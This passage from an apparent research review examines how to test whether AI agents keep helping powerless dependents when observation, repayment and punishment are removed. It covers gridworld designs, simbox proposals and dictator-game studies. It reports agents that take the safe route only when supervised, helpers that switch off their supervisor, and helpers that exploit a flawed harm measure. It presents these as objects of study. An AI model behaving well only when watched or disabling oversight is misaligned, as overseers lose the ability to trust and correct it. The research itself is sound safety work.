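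The gap between reward and performance doesn't show whether the supervisor's presence changed the agent's behaviour. An agent that always takes the shortcut averages 32 points of reward and 17 of performance, while one that does so only when unsupervised averages 44 and 29, so the gap is 15 in both cases. Experimenters therefore have to report behaviour separately for supervised and unsupervised episodes.

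Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models directly on the reward. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, scored about 40 on reward and 25 on performance. If the supervisor was present half the time, an agent that always took the shortcut could not have averaged 40 on reward. So this model had probably learned to take the long route when supervised, which would make it a better example of the problem than the untrained models.

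Gallego let language models write rules for themselves after each batch of attempts, and warned them whenever a step was dangerous according to the hidden performance function. Gemini 3 Flash reached a performance of 41 in every run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a median of 25, compared with 17 under every method that withheld the warnings. (Gallego's text gives 41 for both models, which doesn't match his table.) The warnings arrive even when the supervisor on the grid is absent, so they are in effect a second supervisor. They may be a good way to teach an agent, but in a sealed condition they would reopen the observation channel.

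### What the absent supervisor lacks

The yellow tile harms nobody. An agent that avoids it unsupervised gives up 6 points by keeping a rule, but has no chance to help anyone. Also, only the penalty marks the tile as bad, whereas a trapped robot is in trouble even if nobody is fined for driving past it.

A single switch controls both observation and punishment, and the environment does not include repayment. The supervisor's absence is also temporary, since the program randomly selects at the start of every episode whether the supervisor is present.

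Leike and colleagues left out problems involving several agents because they found them harder to specify as gridworlds. A modified copy of their code, levitation-opensource's *ai-safety-gridworlds* (2022), has since made this easier. Its documentation lists support for several agents, each with its own reward and observations. A dependent needs both, because its gains must not automatically count as the helper's.

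### A gridworld with someone to help

For example, the environment could keep the 50 points for the goal and the loss of 1 point per step, but replace the yellow tile with a weaker robot, the dependent, in a locked cell off the corridor. The direct route takes 8 steps, so a helper that drives past gets 42 points. Unlocking the cell adds 6 steps and leaves the helper with 36. The dependent gains 20 points when freed, but the helper gets none of them. The performance function adds both robots' points, so it gives 56 for a rescue and 42 for driving past.

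Designers can now open each channel separately:

- **Repayment:** the freed dependent gives the helper something worth 10 points.
- **Observation:** a witness is present in half of the episodes, unseen by the helper, and a witnessed refusal brings a fine of 30 points. The fine costs 15 points on average.
- **Punishment:** the dependent shuts a gate in front of a helper that drives past and holds it there for 20 steps.

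The dependent works the gate from inside its cell. If the dependent had to escape first, it would need less help in this condition than in the others, and the designers would have changed two things at once. The witness has to be invisible because a helper that could see the witness would help only when watched, as A2C and Rainbow took the long route when supervised.

Three channels that can each be open or closed make eight conditions.

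| Open channels | Return for helping | Return for driving past | Gain from helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (sealed) | 36 | 42 | −6 |
| Repayment | 46 | 42 | 4 |
| Observation | 36 | 27 | 9 |
| Punishment | 36 | 22 | 14 |
| Repayment and observation | 46 | 27 | 19 |
| Repayment and punishment | 46 | 22 | 24 |
| Observation and punishment | 36 | 7 | 29 |
| All three | 46 | 7 | 39 |

A helper that counts only its own points helps in seven of the eight conditions. If its designers test for selfish motives by closing one channel at a time and leaving the others open, the helper still gains at least 19 points from each rescue. It therefore keeps helping in all three tests, and the designers wrongly conclude that its help doesn't depend on repayment, observation or punishment.

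The designers need the conditions with a single open channel to learn which channel had supported the help, because the sealed condition alone can show only that help ended. If a helper drives past in the sealed condition but stops to help when only repayment is open, repayment is enough to explain its help.

The full set of conditions is practical to run in a world this small. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) trained simple learners in the absent supervisor environment with 50 random seeds for each way of giving reward. At 50 seeds per condition, the helping gridworld would need 400 training runs.

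### Estimating the care weight

If the helper frees the dependent in the sealed condition because it cares, its λ must be above *c*/*b* = 6/20 = 0.3. Designers can estimate λ more closely by moving the cell further from the corridor until the helper stops helping. If the helper accepts a detour of 8 steps but refuses one of 10, its λ is between 0.4 and 0.5.

They can't try a detour of 9 steps, because on a grid every step away from the route requires a step back. But they can get a finer estimate by doubling the dependent's benefit to 40 points. Each extra pair of steps then corresponds to a difference of only 0.05 in λ. If the helper accepts 16 steps and refuses 18, its λ is between 0.4 and 0.45.

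Doubling the benefit also helps distinguish care from warm glow. A helper that follows the λ rule should accept a detour roughly twice as long, while one with a fixed warm glow should accept the same detour.

Learning agents make some moves at random, so they won't switch cleanly from always helping to never helping. Designers would have to run many trials at each distance and find where the share of rescues drops below one half. The estimate of λ also depends on what the helper believes about the benefit. A helper with a λ of 0.8 that thinks freedom is worth 10 points to the dependent behaves the same as one with a λ of 0.4 that knows it is worth 20.

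### Making the seal hold

To give a simple learning agent evidence that certain robots are powerless, the designers might paint them grey and ensure that no grey robot ever recovers, repays a rescue, reports a refusal or shuts a gate.

Deciding when the helper should first meet a grey robot is hard. If they first meet during the evaluation, the helper doesn't know what grey means and will probably treat the robot like any other. If the helper meets many grey robots during training, it learns what grey means, but it also learns to drive past them, because each rescue loses it 6 points. That is a fair result for a helper with nothing in its reward function that favours rescue. But once training has removed the helping, the designers can't tell whether help learned among equals would have carried over to the powerless.

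One compromise is to teach the meaning of the mark in a different task. Suppose the helper can lend any robot a part worth 2 points, and ordinary robots return it with 3 extra points, while grey robots never return it. A helper that lends to ordinary robots but not to grey ones has learned that grey robots don't repay, without having had to choose whether to rescue one. The part should be useless to the borrower, or the helper might lend it out of kindness. Similar exercises could teach the helper that grey robots don't report or retaliate.

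Even a reliable mark doesn't help if something else rewards the rescue. Other robots in the building may see a refusal and later avoid the helper or get in its way. A freed dependent may push a box out of the corridor and shorten the helper's route. Some training methods add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar places, such as the inside of a locked cell.

A less visible leak arises when one neural network controls all the robots and learns from all their rewards. In each rescue, the network gains 20 points as the dependent and loses 6 as the helper, a net gain of 14. It will therefore learn to rescue grey robots even though the rescuing robot gets nothing in return.

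Designers can create another leak by choosing which versions of the agent to keep. If they try twenty and develop only those that help in the sealed condition, they have rewarded helping there. Leike and colleagues similarly argue that training an agent on their gridworlds by peeking at the performance function would not be progress, and that no agent should get feedback on its behaviour in the evaluation environment.

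Designers would struggle to list every possible leak in advance, but they can check for leaks by training an agent from scratch in the sealed condition with no reward except its own points. It should learn to drive past the grey robots. If it rescues them more often than its random moves would explain, something in the environment is rewarding the rescues.

### What the helper is responding to

The test also needs an escape option, like the microphone that the strong robot could switch off. In this gridworld it could be a switch that adds 2 steps to the helper's route and silences the distress signal but leaves the cell locked. A helper that responds only to the noise uses the switch, because that returns 40 and the rescue returns 36. For a helper that weights the dependent's welfare at a λ of 0.5, the rescue is worth 46, so it ignores the switch.

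Using the switch has to give the helper a higher return than rescuing the dependent. If reaching the switch took 8 extra steps, the return from using it would be 34, and both helpers would rescue the dependent. The helper also needs a chance to learn what the switch does, because ignoring a switch it doesn't understand shows nothing about its motives.

Designers also need to know whether the helper would do the same for something that has no welfare. They can put a crate in the cell and let the helper unlock the cell in the same way, which again takes 6 steps. If the helper frees crates as often as robots, it may have a habit of opening cells. But a crate looks different from a robot, so a helper that ignores crates might be responding only to the shape.

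A better comparison uses robots that are identical except for their needs. One gains 20 points by leaving its cell, a second has everything it wants inside and gains nothing by leaving, and a third loses 20 points outside. A helper guided by the dependent's welfare frees only the first robot, while a helper acting from habit frees all three. The helper must be able to see each robot's condition, for example on a battery gauge.

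This works only if the helper can read the gauge. In another of the 2017 gridworlds, a safe agent accepts the risk that a certain tile will shut it down. The language model Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well there, but when Çağatan and Zhao examined its moves, they found that its good behaviour came from a misunderstanding. The model had mistaken the tile for an item to collect and walked straight into it. After the shutdown, it concluded that it had picked the item up.

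Misunderstanding can also look like indifference. In a boat-race gridworld, Qwen3-235B-Instruct's average performance rose from −9.06 to 21.96 after the researchers told it that the agent should complete laps. A helper that drives past a locked cell may not know that the robot inside wants to get out, or that the helper can open the door.

Designers can check this with a task that rewards understanding the need. For example, they might give the helper 5 points for going to whichever of two robots has the emptier battery. If it does this reliably but still drives past the robot in the cell, they can rule out an inability to read the gauge. They can also ask a language model what the dependent needs, but the model may take the question as a sign that somebody is interested in the answer, so it is safer to ask after the choice.

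### Frozen policies and extinction curves

The check in *Parenting* used a finished policy, so it shows what training had produced but not how long the behaviour would last. To measure its persistence, designers would let the helper keep learning in the sealed condition and plot the share of dependents it frees against the number of episodes, producing an extinction curve if help declines.

How quickly help declines depends on how the helper learned to help, and the test result can be misleading. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the helper moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each outcome. If only repayment was possible in training, it again stops helping after five unrewarded rescues, when its estimate for helping falls below the 42 points it expects from driving past.

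If only punishment was open in training, the helper expects 36 from helping and 22 from driving past. Sealing the condition doesn't change what it gets for a rescue. Driving past would now return 42, but the helper doesn't find this out as long as it always stops. If it drives past by chance in one episode out of 20, it needs 12 such episodes, or about 240 episodes in total, before its estimate for driving past rises above 36. Help learned to avoid punishment lasts almost 50 times as long as help learned to earn repayment, and for most of that time the curve is as flat as a caring helper's would be.

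Designers can shorten this by blocking the way to the cell in some episodes, so that the helper has to drive past and learns that no gate shuts in front of it.

They also need something to compare the curve with. If the helper that had learned from trade moved its estimate by only a hundredth each time, it would stop after 51 rescues instead of five, and it would look caring in a 20-episode evaluation. One solution is to run the same test on two agents, one rewarded only for its own points and the other also rewarded for the dependent's welfare. The evaluation is long enough when the first has stopped helping and the second has not.

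The designers wrote this simple agent's reward function, so they already know whether it counts the dependent's welfare. They can use the curve to check the environment and measure how long a habit lasts. They would learn more from the curve of a system whose reward function they don't fully understand, such as one that imitates human social drives.

### Cannell's simbox

A grey mark is enough for an agent that can't reason about why it is there. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell (2022) proposes testing agents with roughly human intelligence by having them grow up in a "simbox" (short for simulation sandbox), a simulated world, without learning that it is simulated. The first simboxes could be text adventures run by a language model, and later ones would resemble complex video games. The agents would cooperate and compete to survive, with magic in place of technology, until one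 of them gained power over the whole world.

The winner must then choose between giving up its own life to revive all the other agents and empower them permanently, and keeping its power for good while the others stay dead. In the terms used here, this is very nearly a sealed condition. A dead winner can't collect a favour or enjoy a good name, and the others can't retaliate if it leaves them dead. Human judges watch and score the winner's behaviour, but the scores never go back into the simulation, so the agents can't learn from them.

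Even an agent with a very small λ could choose the sacrifice. Suppose there are 1,000 dead agents, and the winner values its own life and endless rule as much as 50 ordinary lives. Then *c*/*b* is 50/1,000, and any λ above 0.05 favours the sacrifice. An agent with a λ just above 0.05 would still refuse to spend 6 steps freeing one robot that gains 20 points. Cannell also wants many smaller evaluations. He suggests copying the other agents out of the simulation and asking them which winner's world they would choose to live in, so that the dependents would score the winners.

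Cannell thinks the agents' religion is a bigger problem than the risk that they escape. If they believe that life is a test and that an afterlife rewards the good, they have a selfish reason to behave altruistically, and the judges can't tell how they would behave without it. Even though the belief is false, it makes the agents think they are being watched, and an eternal reward can outweigh any sacrifice. The judges could inspect the agents' thoughts, but Cannell suspects that doing so for every important decision would be too expensive.

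Cannell would rather design worlds whose cultures have no such belief, or whose gods judge people by rules unrelated to kindness. He notes that the Aztecs had a special paradise for people killed by lightning or drowning. He admits that human societies have repeatedly come to believe in divine judgement, though he takes some encouragement from Greek philosophy and Confucianism. Intelligent agents might well invent the idea themselves, however carefully the designers wrote the agents' scriptures.

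The most serious objection to the simbox is that the AI people eventually use will have had a different upbringing, and will know about computers, simulations and tests. Cannell answers that a simbox evaluates the architecture, the general design of the mind, more than any individual agent. But he also writes that the training environment matters more than the architecture or the objective in shaping a mind. If so, raising the same architecture on the internet instead of in a village with wizards changes the factor that matters most. Byrnes's doubts about sandbox testing, described earlier, rest partly on this difference.

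The proposal also doesn't fit language models trained on human text, because that text describes simulations and the models may recognise a test. Cannell did not expect language models, as they stood in 2022, to scale to AGI, and he opposed giving an untested AGI access to humanity's accumulated knowledge. Developers have trained their most capable systems on that knowledge, so to use a simbox they would have to train separate agents without it and hope the results carried over.

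The judges' scores can also shape the agents' behaviour, even if no agent ever suspects anything. Cannell wants researchers to try many designs and improve them over repeated tests. The agents never see the scores, but the scores determine which designs survive, much as human judgements determine which AI systems get copied in Lo and Zhao's model. After enough rounds, this could favour designs that look altruistic to the judges. Inspecting the agents' thoughts would reduce the problem if the judges could understand them.

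Byrnes also questions how the agents would become altruistic. In Cannell's design, they first seek empowerment for themselves (roughly, having many future options) and gradually come to seek it for others instead. Cannell believes human infants also learn mainly from a drive for empowerment, along with curiosity. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes argues that infants can't work out which actions will empower them. He thinks people have a collection of specific drives, such as a fear of heights, which together only approximate a drive for empowerment, and he warns that such approximations tend to fail in new environments. If he is right, human development is not an example of Cannell's design working, and the case for the design would depend almost entirely on the simulations.

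Agents intelligent enough for this test might have interests of their own, and most of them die before the winner makes its choice. Cannell suggests avoiding or faking their pain where possible, and storing every agent of moral worth so someone can revive it later.

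## Experiments with simulated learning agents

Researchers have trained agents far simpler than Cannell's alongside partners that have nothing to offer. Most of these experiments examine what makes an agent start helping. Very few then change the agent's circumstances to test whether it keeps helping.

### Seeing a partner's hunger and sharing it

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) based their simplest environment on capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, has none. A well-fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step and then stays hungry until it gets food. At every step the Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner. The Partner has no actions, so it can't repay, report or retaliate.

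The Possessor's reward is homeostatic, meaning it comes from keeping an internal state close to a set point, as a body does with its temperature. A number called the drive, *D*, is about 0.05 when an agent is fed and about 3 when it is hungry. The Possessor gains reward when its drive falls and loses reward when it rises.

Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor and trained each one 20 times. One version responded only to its own drive. Another could also see whether the Partner was hungry. A third couldn't see this, but half of the Partner's drive counted towards its own:

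*D* = *D*(Possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(Partner).

The last version had both the sight and the coupling.

The uncoupled Possessors rarely passed food, whether or not they could see the Partner's hunger, and their episodes stayed short. The coupled Possessors learned to keep both agents alive for long stretches. Those that couldn't see the Partner's hunger passed food very often and gave the Partner more than it needed, while those that could see it passed food mostly when the Partner was hungry.

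The coupling is in effect a care weight (λ) of 0.5, much higher than helping requires in this environment. A Possessor that eats the food is certain to stay fed, while one that passes it has a 10% risk of hunger. A hungry Partner that receives food is certain to recover. The ratio *c*/*b* is therefore about 0.1.

One possible leak is that the episode ends for both agents if either stays hungry for ten steps, so the Partner's starvation could in principle hurt the Possessor. But the reward is for changes in drive, so a Possessor that always eats gets zero from every further step and loses nothing when the episode ends. The uncoupled Possessors, which also serve as the check for leaks described earlier, let the Partner starve, so in practice all three channels were closed.

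In a second environment, the Partner sits at one end of a five-cell corridor and the food is at the other. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, also made this version more realistic by removing the Possessor's direct access to the Partner's energy. Each agent instead displays an "expression", five numbers that a fixed network computes from its energy. The Possessor learns to estimate its own energy from its own expression, then applies what it has learned to the Partner's expression.

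Pairs survived for about 350 steps when the Possessor could only observe. This is roughly how long a Partner lasts without food. It uses 0.003 units of energy per step and dies after losing 1 unit, which takes 333 steps from the set point. Pairs with coupled Possessors averaged 2,147 steps, and those with both coupling and observation averaged between 2,625 and 2,812.

The Possessor gave up almost nothing by helping in the corridor. A round trip to feed the Partner takes about 10 steps and supplies enough energy for 33. The Possessor needs only 2 of those 33 steps to feed itself and has nothing else to do. An uncoupled Possessor still let the Partner starve, because making the trip did not increase its reward.

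Yoshida and Man's third environment is an open field where both agents can move, become immobile through hunger or accident, and feed each other, so repayment is possible. Uncoupled agents didn't learn to help there either, which shows that the possibility of repayment doesn't produce helping if agents never learn its value during training.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with a small controller that plans ahead but does not learn. The Partner's death no longer ends the helper's episode, which removes that possible incentive to keep the Partner alive. In a one-step version, the helper starts with an energy of 0.55 and the Partner with 0.20. If the helper eats, they end at 0.79 and 0.19, and if it passes the food, they end at 0.54 and 0.44. Passing therefore leaves the helper with 0.25 less energy than eating would, and the Partner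 with 0.25 more. The helper switches from eating to passing when the coupling strength reaches about 0.91. This is slightly below the 1.0 that the equal loss and gain would suggest, because the controller scores predicted distress rather than energy.

Sanyal then disabled the coupling in a helper that had been passing food, and the helper stopped passing it. The helper also stopped when he fed an incorrect energy reading into the coupling. A sham intervention that left the channel intact had no effect. These tests are a useful check that the helper responds to this particular partner's state, but they provide no evidence about learning.

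### Empathic DQN and helping by widening choices

Two older projects tried to make agents considerate without specifying in detail what others want. In one of them, *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) modified a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Their robot also estimates what its future would be worth if it were in the other agent's position. It weights its own value by β, called selfishness, and the imagined value by 1 − β. The ratio of the second weight to the first is λ = (1 − β)/β, so a β of 0.5 counts both parties equally.

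In one gridworld, the robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns 1 point for every step it survives, up to 500. When the two collide, the one above or to the right harms the other. A harmed cat disappears, which removes the only danger in the room. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived longer, so sparing the cat lowered the robot's score. The cat can end the robot's run, but its attacks don't depend on what the robot has done, so they are not retaliation. The cat therefore cannot repay, observe or punish the robot's choices, but the environment tests whether the robot avoids harm more than whether it helps.

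The second gridworld is closer to a test of giving. A robot and a randomly moving human collect nine batteries. Each one's first battery is worth 1 point, its second 0.9, and so on. A robot that takes all nine earns 5.4 points, but if it takes five and the human finds the other four, they earn 7.4 in total. Robots with lower β left more batteries, even though the human could not reward them for it, and the division was most equal at a β of 0.5.

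Bussmann and colleagues gave the robot a built-in way to imagine itself in the cat's place, which worked even when the cat was out of view. They noted that the robot's own rewards are a poor guide to another agent's, since a robot may get reward for plugging itself into a wall and a cat does not. *EMOTE* (2023) addressed this by inferring the other agent's rewards from its behaviour. It also made the helper's sacrifice clearer, since in one environment the helper loses reward by pressing a button that opens a door for the other agent.

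Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*, rewarded a helper for increasing the choices open to another agent, the leader, without referring to the leader's goals. They reasoned that most goals are easier to reach with more options. The simplest measure of choice is the number of different states the leader can reach within *n* steps. Another measure, which takes less computation, is how unpredictable the leader's next move is.

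Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the leader first and froze it, so it couldn't learn to repay help or punish neglect. In one task, the leader's goal was an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper learned to stand there if it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later steps. In a foraging task that needed two agents per apple, the leader collected 94.3% of the possible reward with a cooperative partner and 4.0% with one that moved at random. A helper trained only to increase the leader's choices did nearly as well as one that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers that nobody else could see learned to shield the leader from its pursuers, and did so better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward. The researchers think this is because being caught is rare, while the measure of choice gives feedback at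 every step.

The dependents in these tasks also could not repay, observe or punish the helpers, but the helpers had no work of their own to give up. When *c* is zero, any λ above zero is enough to produce helping, so the experiments can't measure how much a helper would sacrifice.

These experiments do show how a helper can hinder the leader when it maximises the leader's choices as a stand-in for welfare. In another task, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. Helpers that looked only a short way ahead, but still gave weight to later steps, stood in the entrance and blocked the leader, because a dead end offers few choices. Helpers that looked further ahead did not do this. A more basic version of the problem would remain in the helping gridworld described earlier, where one robot has everything it wants inside its cell and another is worse off outside, because a helper that maximises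 choice would tend to open both cells.

Cannell intended agents to acquire a similar drive to empower others. Yoshida and Man returned to measuring directly how well the partner is doing. This avoids the problem of relying on a stand-in for the partner's welfare, but it requires designers to know what counts as doing well.

### An agent trained to reciprocate

Agents trained for reciprocity can contain a very similar formula. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that learns a cooperative policy and a defecting policy at once. The agent estimates its partner's return by putting itself in the partner's place, as Empathic DQN does. It adds a multiple of this estimate to its own return for the cooperative policy and subtracts a multiple for the defecting one. It also predicts how the partner will respond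 to each of its actions, and it chooses between the two policies using a running score of cooperation.

In games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one agent of this kind could get ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. It succeeds because its partner can respond, so all the games allow the partner to do so.

The agent's λ is in effect positive toward partners that cooperate and negative toward those that don't. Morri and colleagues did not test it with a powerless dependent, and their method assumes that both players have the same actions available. But a dependent that can never reciprocate would probably look like a defector. The agent would then switch to the policy that lowers the dependent's payoff, which is worse than not helping. An agent can therefore place a large weight on its partner's welfare during training and still be unlikely to help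 in a sealed condition. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports a related breakdown among language-model agents sharing a resource. Their survival rate fell by 34.5% to 87.3% as one agent gained more power over the rest.

### Care after the supervisor leaves

Balogh's *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) comes closer to testing persistence. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed that AI should relate to people as a mother relates to her child. Balogh reverses these roles during training, so the helper is the "child" network. A "mother" network supervises it and then disappears.

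People in this small simulated world become thirsty and must get water within two steps. The helper can serve them, work on its own task for a reward, or replace water that has been poisoned. Whoever receives clean water gives thanks worth 3 points. A helper that serves people only for these thanks stops when the reward for its own task exceeds 3 points. Fining it for neglect raises this threshold by the size of the fine, to 13 for a fine of 10 and to 1,003 for a fine of 1,000, but a large enough reward still makes it stop.

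Balogh therefore separates concern from reward. A learned measure scores every action from 0 to 1 based on the harm it could lead to for the recipient, including harm that becomes unavoidable later. Higher scores mean less harm. If any action scores at least 0.5, the helper may not take one that scores below 0.5. It chooses the permitted action it values most for itself, and its reward never changes the measure.

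In the main test, Balogh removed the supervisor, raised the number of people from two to four, added a new way of asking for water, and increased the reward for the helper's own task from 2 to 60. The helper kept learning throughout. In all five runs, harm stayed at the unavoidable minimum, which occurs when the water is poisoned and there is no time to replace it.

Removing the supervisor eliminated observation and punishment. The helper could still be repaid, but 3 points of thanks can't explain why it gave up 60. This is stronger evidence that helping persists than anything in the earlier experiments. However, it comes from a single-author preprint about a tiny world, and the guarantee assumes that the helper correctly predicts the consequences of its actions.

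The design also prevents anyone from estimating λ by increasing the reward a helper gives up to help, because the helper never trades its own reward against serious harm. The protection covers only the people who need water. When Balogh let helpers in a related setup switch off the supervisor, they did so if the thanks were worth less than about 82% of the reward for their own task. He has no general result on whether a helper that could remove the veto would keep it.

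### The circularity objection

Yoshida and Man included half of the Partner's hunger in the Possessor's reward, and the Possessor fed the Partner. A critic could object that this shows only that the training worked, and that the help will last as long as the reward does.

This is largely right. Sanyal argues that coupling is more than a relabelled social reward, because the partner's distress enters the agent's internal state rather than appearing as a separate goal. That is a real difference in mechanism, but a designer still chose the coupling strength. In Yoshida and Man's version, even the mechanism is hard to distinguish from a social reward. The agent gets reward when *D* falls, and *D* includes half of the Partner's drive, so feeding the Partner earns reward.

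The failure of mere observation is also partly built into the design. As Sanyal acknowledges, when the coupling is zero, the partner's state cannot affect his controller's score. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) cites Yoshida and Man's result to support the idea that care can grow out of having a vulnerable body. But all four versions of the Possessor had the same vulnerable body, and only those with added coupling helped.

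Balogh proves more generally that if a learner's reward and inputs do not depend on what counts as harm to the recipient, swapping the labels "harm" and "benefit" leaves every step of its learning unchanged. He ran this swap and got an identical policy. For care to arise, the learner must therefore receive some signal that depends on what harms or benefits the recipient, whether as direct concern or as something like thanks. The theorem doesn't rule out care arising from richer training, where such signals may be plentiful.

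The fact that designers supplied an agent's concern can't show that it is fake if all concern has to come from somewhere, as human sympathy does. But it does mean that these experiments mainly check the environment, as an extinction curve from a simple gridworld agent would. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled and coupled Possessors behaved as expected from their reward functions, which is a reason to trust a similar environment when testing an agent whose reward function is unknown.

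For such an agent, λ would have to be estimated from behaviour. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) does this from recordings of agents interacting, on a scale from −1 (harming others matters as much as one's own welfare) to 1 (others' welfare matters as much as one's own). The method assumes that the agents act almost optimally and know each other's rewards. Recordings from a sealed condition would probably be the most useful, because the expectation of return favours could not inflate the estimate.

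### New dependents, higher costs and escape

Even designers who write an agent's concern for others themselves may not know whom it covers. Balogh's early helpers learned to care for two named people, Anna and Béla, but then failed a new person, Cili, in a quarter to a third of cases. The helpers had learned whom to help as well as how. Replacing names with random codes didn't solve this, even with ten people in training. When Balogh made the network process everyone in the same way, the measure it learned with two people worked without further training in a world of 128. But the network did not discover the rule that people are interchangeable, which Balogh had supplied.

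Yoshida and Man's experiment depends on a similar assumption. The Possessor can read the Partner's expression only because both agents express hunger in the same way. A dependent that shows distress differently might get no food from a helper whose λ is 0.5. Yoshida and Man could test this by training the agents and then changing the network that produces the Partner's expressions.

Sanyal also moved his controller to a corridor where it had to fetch food and carry it past a hazard. When both agents used little energy, it helped at every coupling strength he tried from 0.25 upward. When they used more, it never helped, even at a strength of 1. Sanyal interprets this as a limit on what coupling can achieve in the time and energy available. From the behaviour alone, a designer could easily conclude that the helper had stopped caring. A test that makes helping harder should therefore include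 a helper with a very high λ, to confirm that a rescue is still possible and that the helper can plan one.

None of these environments offers an escape option. With direct coupling, the simulator adds the Partner's true hunger to the Possessor's drive, so looking away would not reduce the drive. In the version that reads expressions, the drive depends on what the Possessor perceives. If an unseen Partner affected the drive in the same way as a fed one, the Possessor would do better to lower a screen in front of the Partner than to fetch food, like the robot that switches off its microphone.

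The Possessor might also learn to misread the Partner. Yoshida and Man's training gives it no incentive to do so, because the part that reads expressions learns only from how accurately it recovers the Possessor's own energy. Balogh compared helpers that had inherited a measure of harm that failed to count some harmful actions. Helpers that corrected the measure using only what happened to recipients closed this gap. When the helper's own reward could also change the measure, the helper exploited the gap in four out of five runs.

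## Human experiments that hide the giver or disarm the recipient

Economists and psychologists can't look up a person's reward function, as the designers of a simulated agent can, so they change what people can expect in return for helping and watch whether they still help. Many use the dictator game mentioned earlier, in which one person, the dictator, anonymously divides money between himself and a recipient. The recipient must accept whatever he gets, and the two play only once.

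In a dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides how to split money with a recipient who can't repay or punish them. A dictator who wants only money should keep it all, but most give some away. *Giving in Dictator Games* (Koch and Normann, 2006) reports that in a 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, 70% of dictators gave something and recipients got 24% of the money on average.

The strong robot's rescue had a *c*/*b* of 0.3, but a dictator who gives up a dollar provides only a dollar, so her *c*/*b* is 1. Under the λ rule, she gives only if she values a stranger's money more than her own. A dictator with a λ of 0.5 would keep everything, even though she would give up $6 for a stranger to get $20. So a dictator who keeps everything may still care a good deal about the recipient. Those who give may have other reasons, such as a dislike of unequal shares or a belief that the recipient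 needs the money more. Eckel and Grossman found in 1996 that dictators gave more when they knew the recipient deserved aid.

### Hiding the gift from the experimenter

In an ordinary dictator game, the experimenter can find out what each dictator gave. Hoffman and colleagues suspected in 1994 that dictators care about the experimenter's opinion, so they designed a double-blind version in which the experimenter can't tell who made which decision.

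Koch and Normann copied the procedure closely at Royal Holloway, University of London. Fifteen participants sat in separate cubicles. One, chosen by ballot, acted as monitor and handed each of the others a sealed envelope at random. Twelve of the envelopes each held ten £1 coins and ten metal discs of the same size and weight, and the other two each held 20 discs. Each participant who received an envelope privately put any ten of the objects into a padded return envelope, dropped it in a box on the way out and took the other ten home. Even if every dictator kept all the money, the experimenters could not tell whether a particular return envelope full of discs came from one of them or from someone who had no money to give.

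In Hoffman and colleagues' double-blind game, only 36% of dictators gave anything, and recipients got 9.2% of the money. Those who gave also gave less, about a quarter of their money on average, compared with about a third for givers in Forsythe and colleagues' game.

Researchers dispute how much of this drop comes from anonymity. Bolton and colleagues (1998) found no significant effect of hiding decisions from the experimenter, and thought that differences in context, such as the written instructions, could explain why dictator experiments have produced different results. Double-blind instructions that explain at length how nobody will learn a dictator's decision also suggest that the dictator may want to hide it. Frohlich and colleagues (2001) raised doubts about credibility, and a dictator who doubts that a recipient exists has little reason to give.

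But researchers who add an observer, or just a picture of stylised eyes, tend to get larger gifts. Koch and Normann also found almost the same low level of giving as Hoffman and colleagues, in another country and more than ten years later. About a third of dictators give under this procedure, whatever the reason the others stop.

### Hiding the gift from the recipient

Even an anonymous dictator may dislike the recipient knowing that someone kept all the money. Koch and Normann tested this by posting the gifts to recipients chosen at random from British phone directories. In one version, the envelope also contained the game's instructions, so the recipient could work out how kind or selfish the dictator had been. In the other, the recipient got only the money and never learned that there was an experiment.

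Each version of the game had 36 dictators with £10 each. When recipients would know about the game, 15 dictators gave something (42%) and the average gift was £1.03. When recipients would not know, 13 gave something (36%) and the average was £0.94. Koch and Normann (2005) concluded in their first draft that the people who give are "purely internally motivated".

The experiment is too small to support such a firm conclusion. A 95% confidence interval for the difference between 42% and 36% runs from about −17 to 28 percentage points. The recipient's knowledge might have no effect, or it might raise the share of dictators who give by 25 percentage points.

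Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, showed that some people care a lot about what the recipient knows. At Carnegie Mellon University, 40 dictators first decided how to divide $10 and gave $2.40 on average. Before any recipient had heard about the game, the experimenters offered each dictator $9 to leave it. The recipient would then get nothing and never know about the game. Eleven dictators (28%) took the offer, including nine who had just decided to give something.

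Neither greed nor concern for the recipient's welfare explains this choice. A greedy dictator could have stayed and kept $10, while a caring one could have stayed, kept $9 and given $1. Dana and colleagues suggest that some dictators give because they don't want to disappoint the recipient's expectations. Let *g* be the gift, *e* the gift that the dictator thinks the recipient expects, and *s* how sensitive she is to the gap between them. Staying in the game is then worth

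10 − *g* − *s* × |*e* − *g*|.

Suppose her *s* is 0.5 and she thinks the recipient expects $5. Giving $5 is worth 5 to her, and keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. Leaving is worth 9, because a recipient who has never heard of the game expects nothing. Any dictator with the same belief and an *s* between 0.2 and 1 would keep all the money if she had to stay but would rather pay $1 to leave. If her *s* is above 1, she gives $5 when she has to stay, so she keeps $4 more by leaving.

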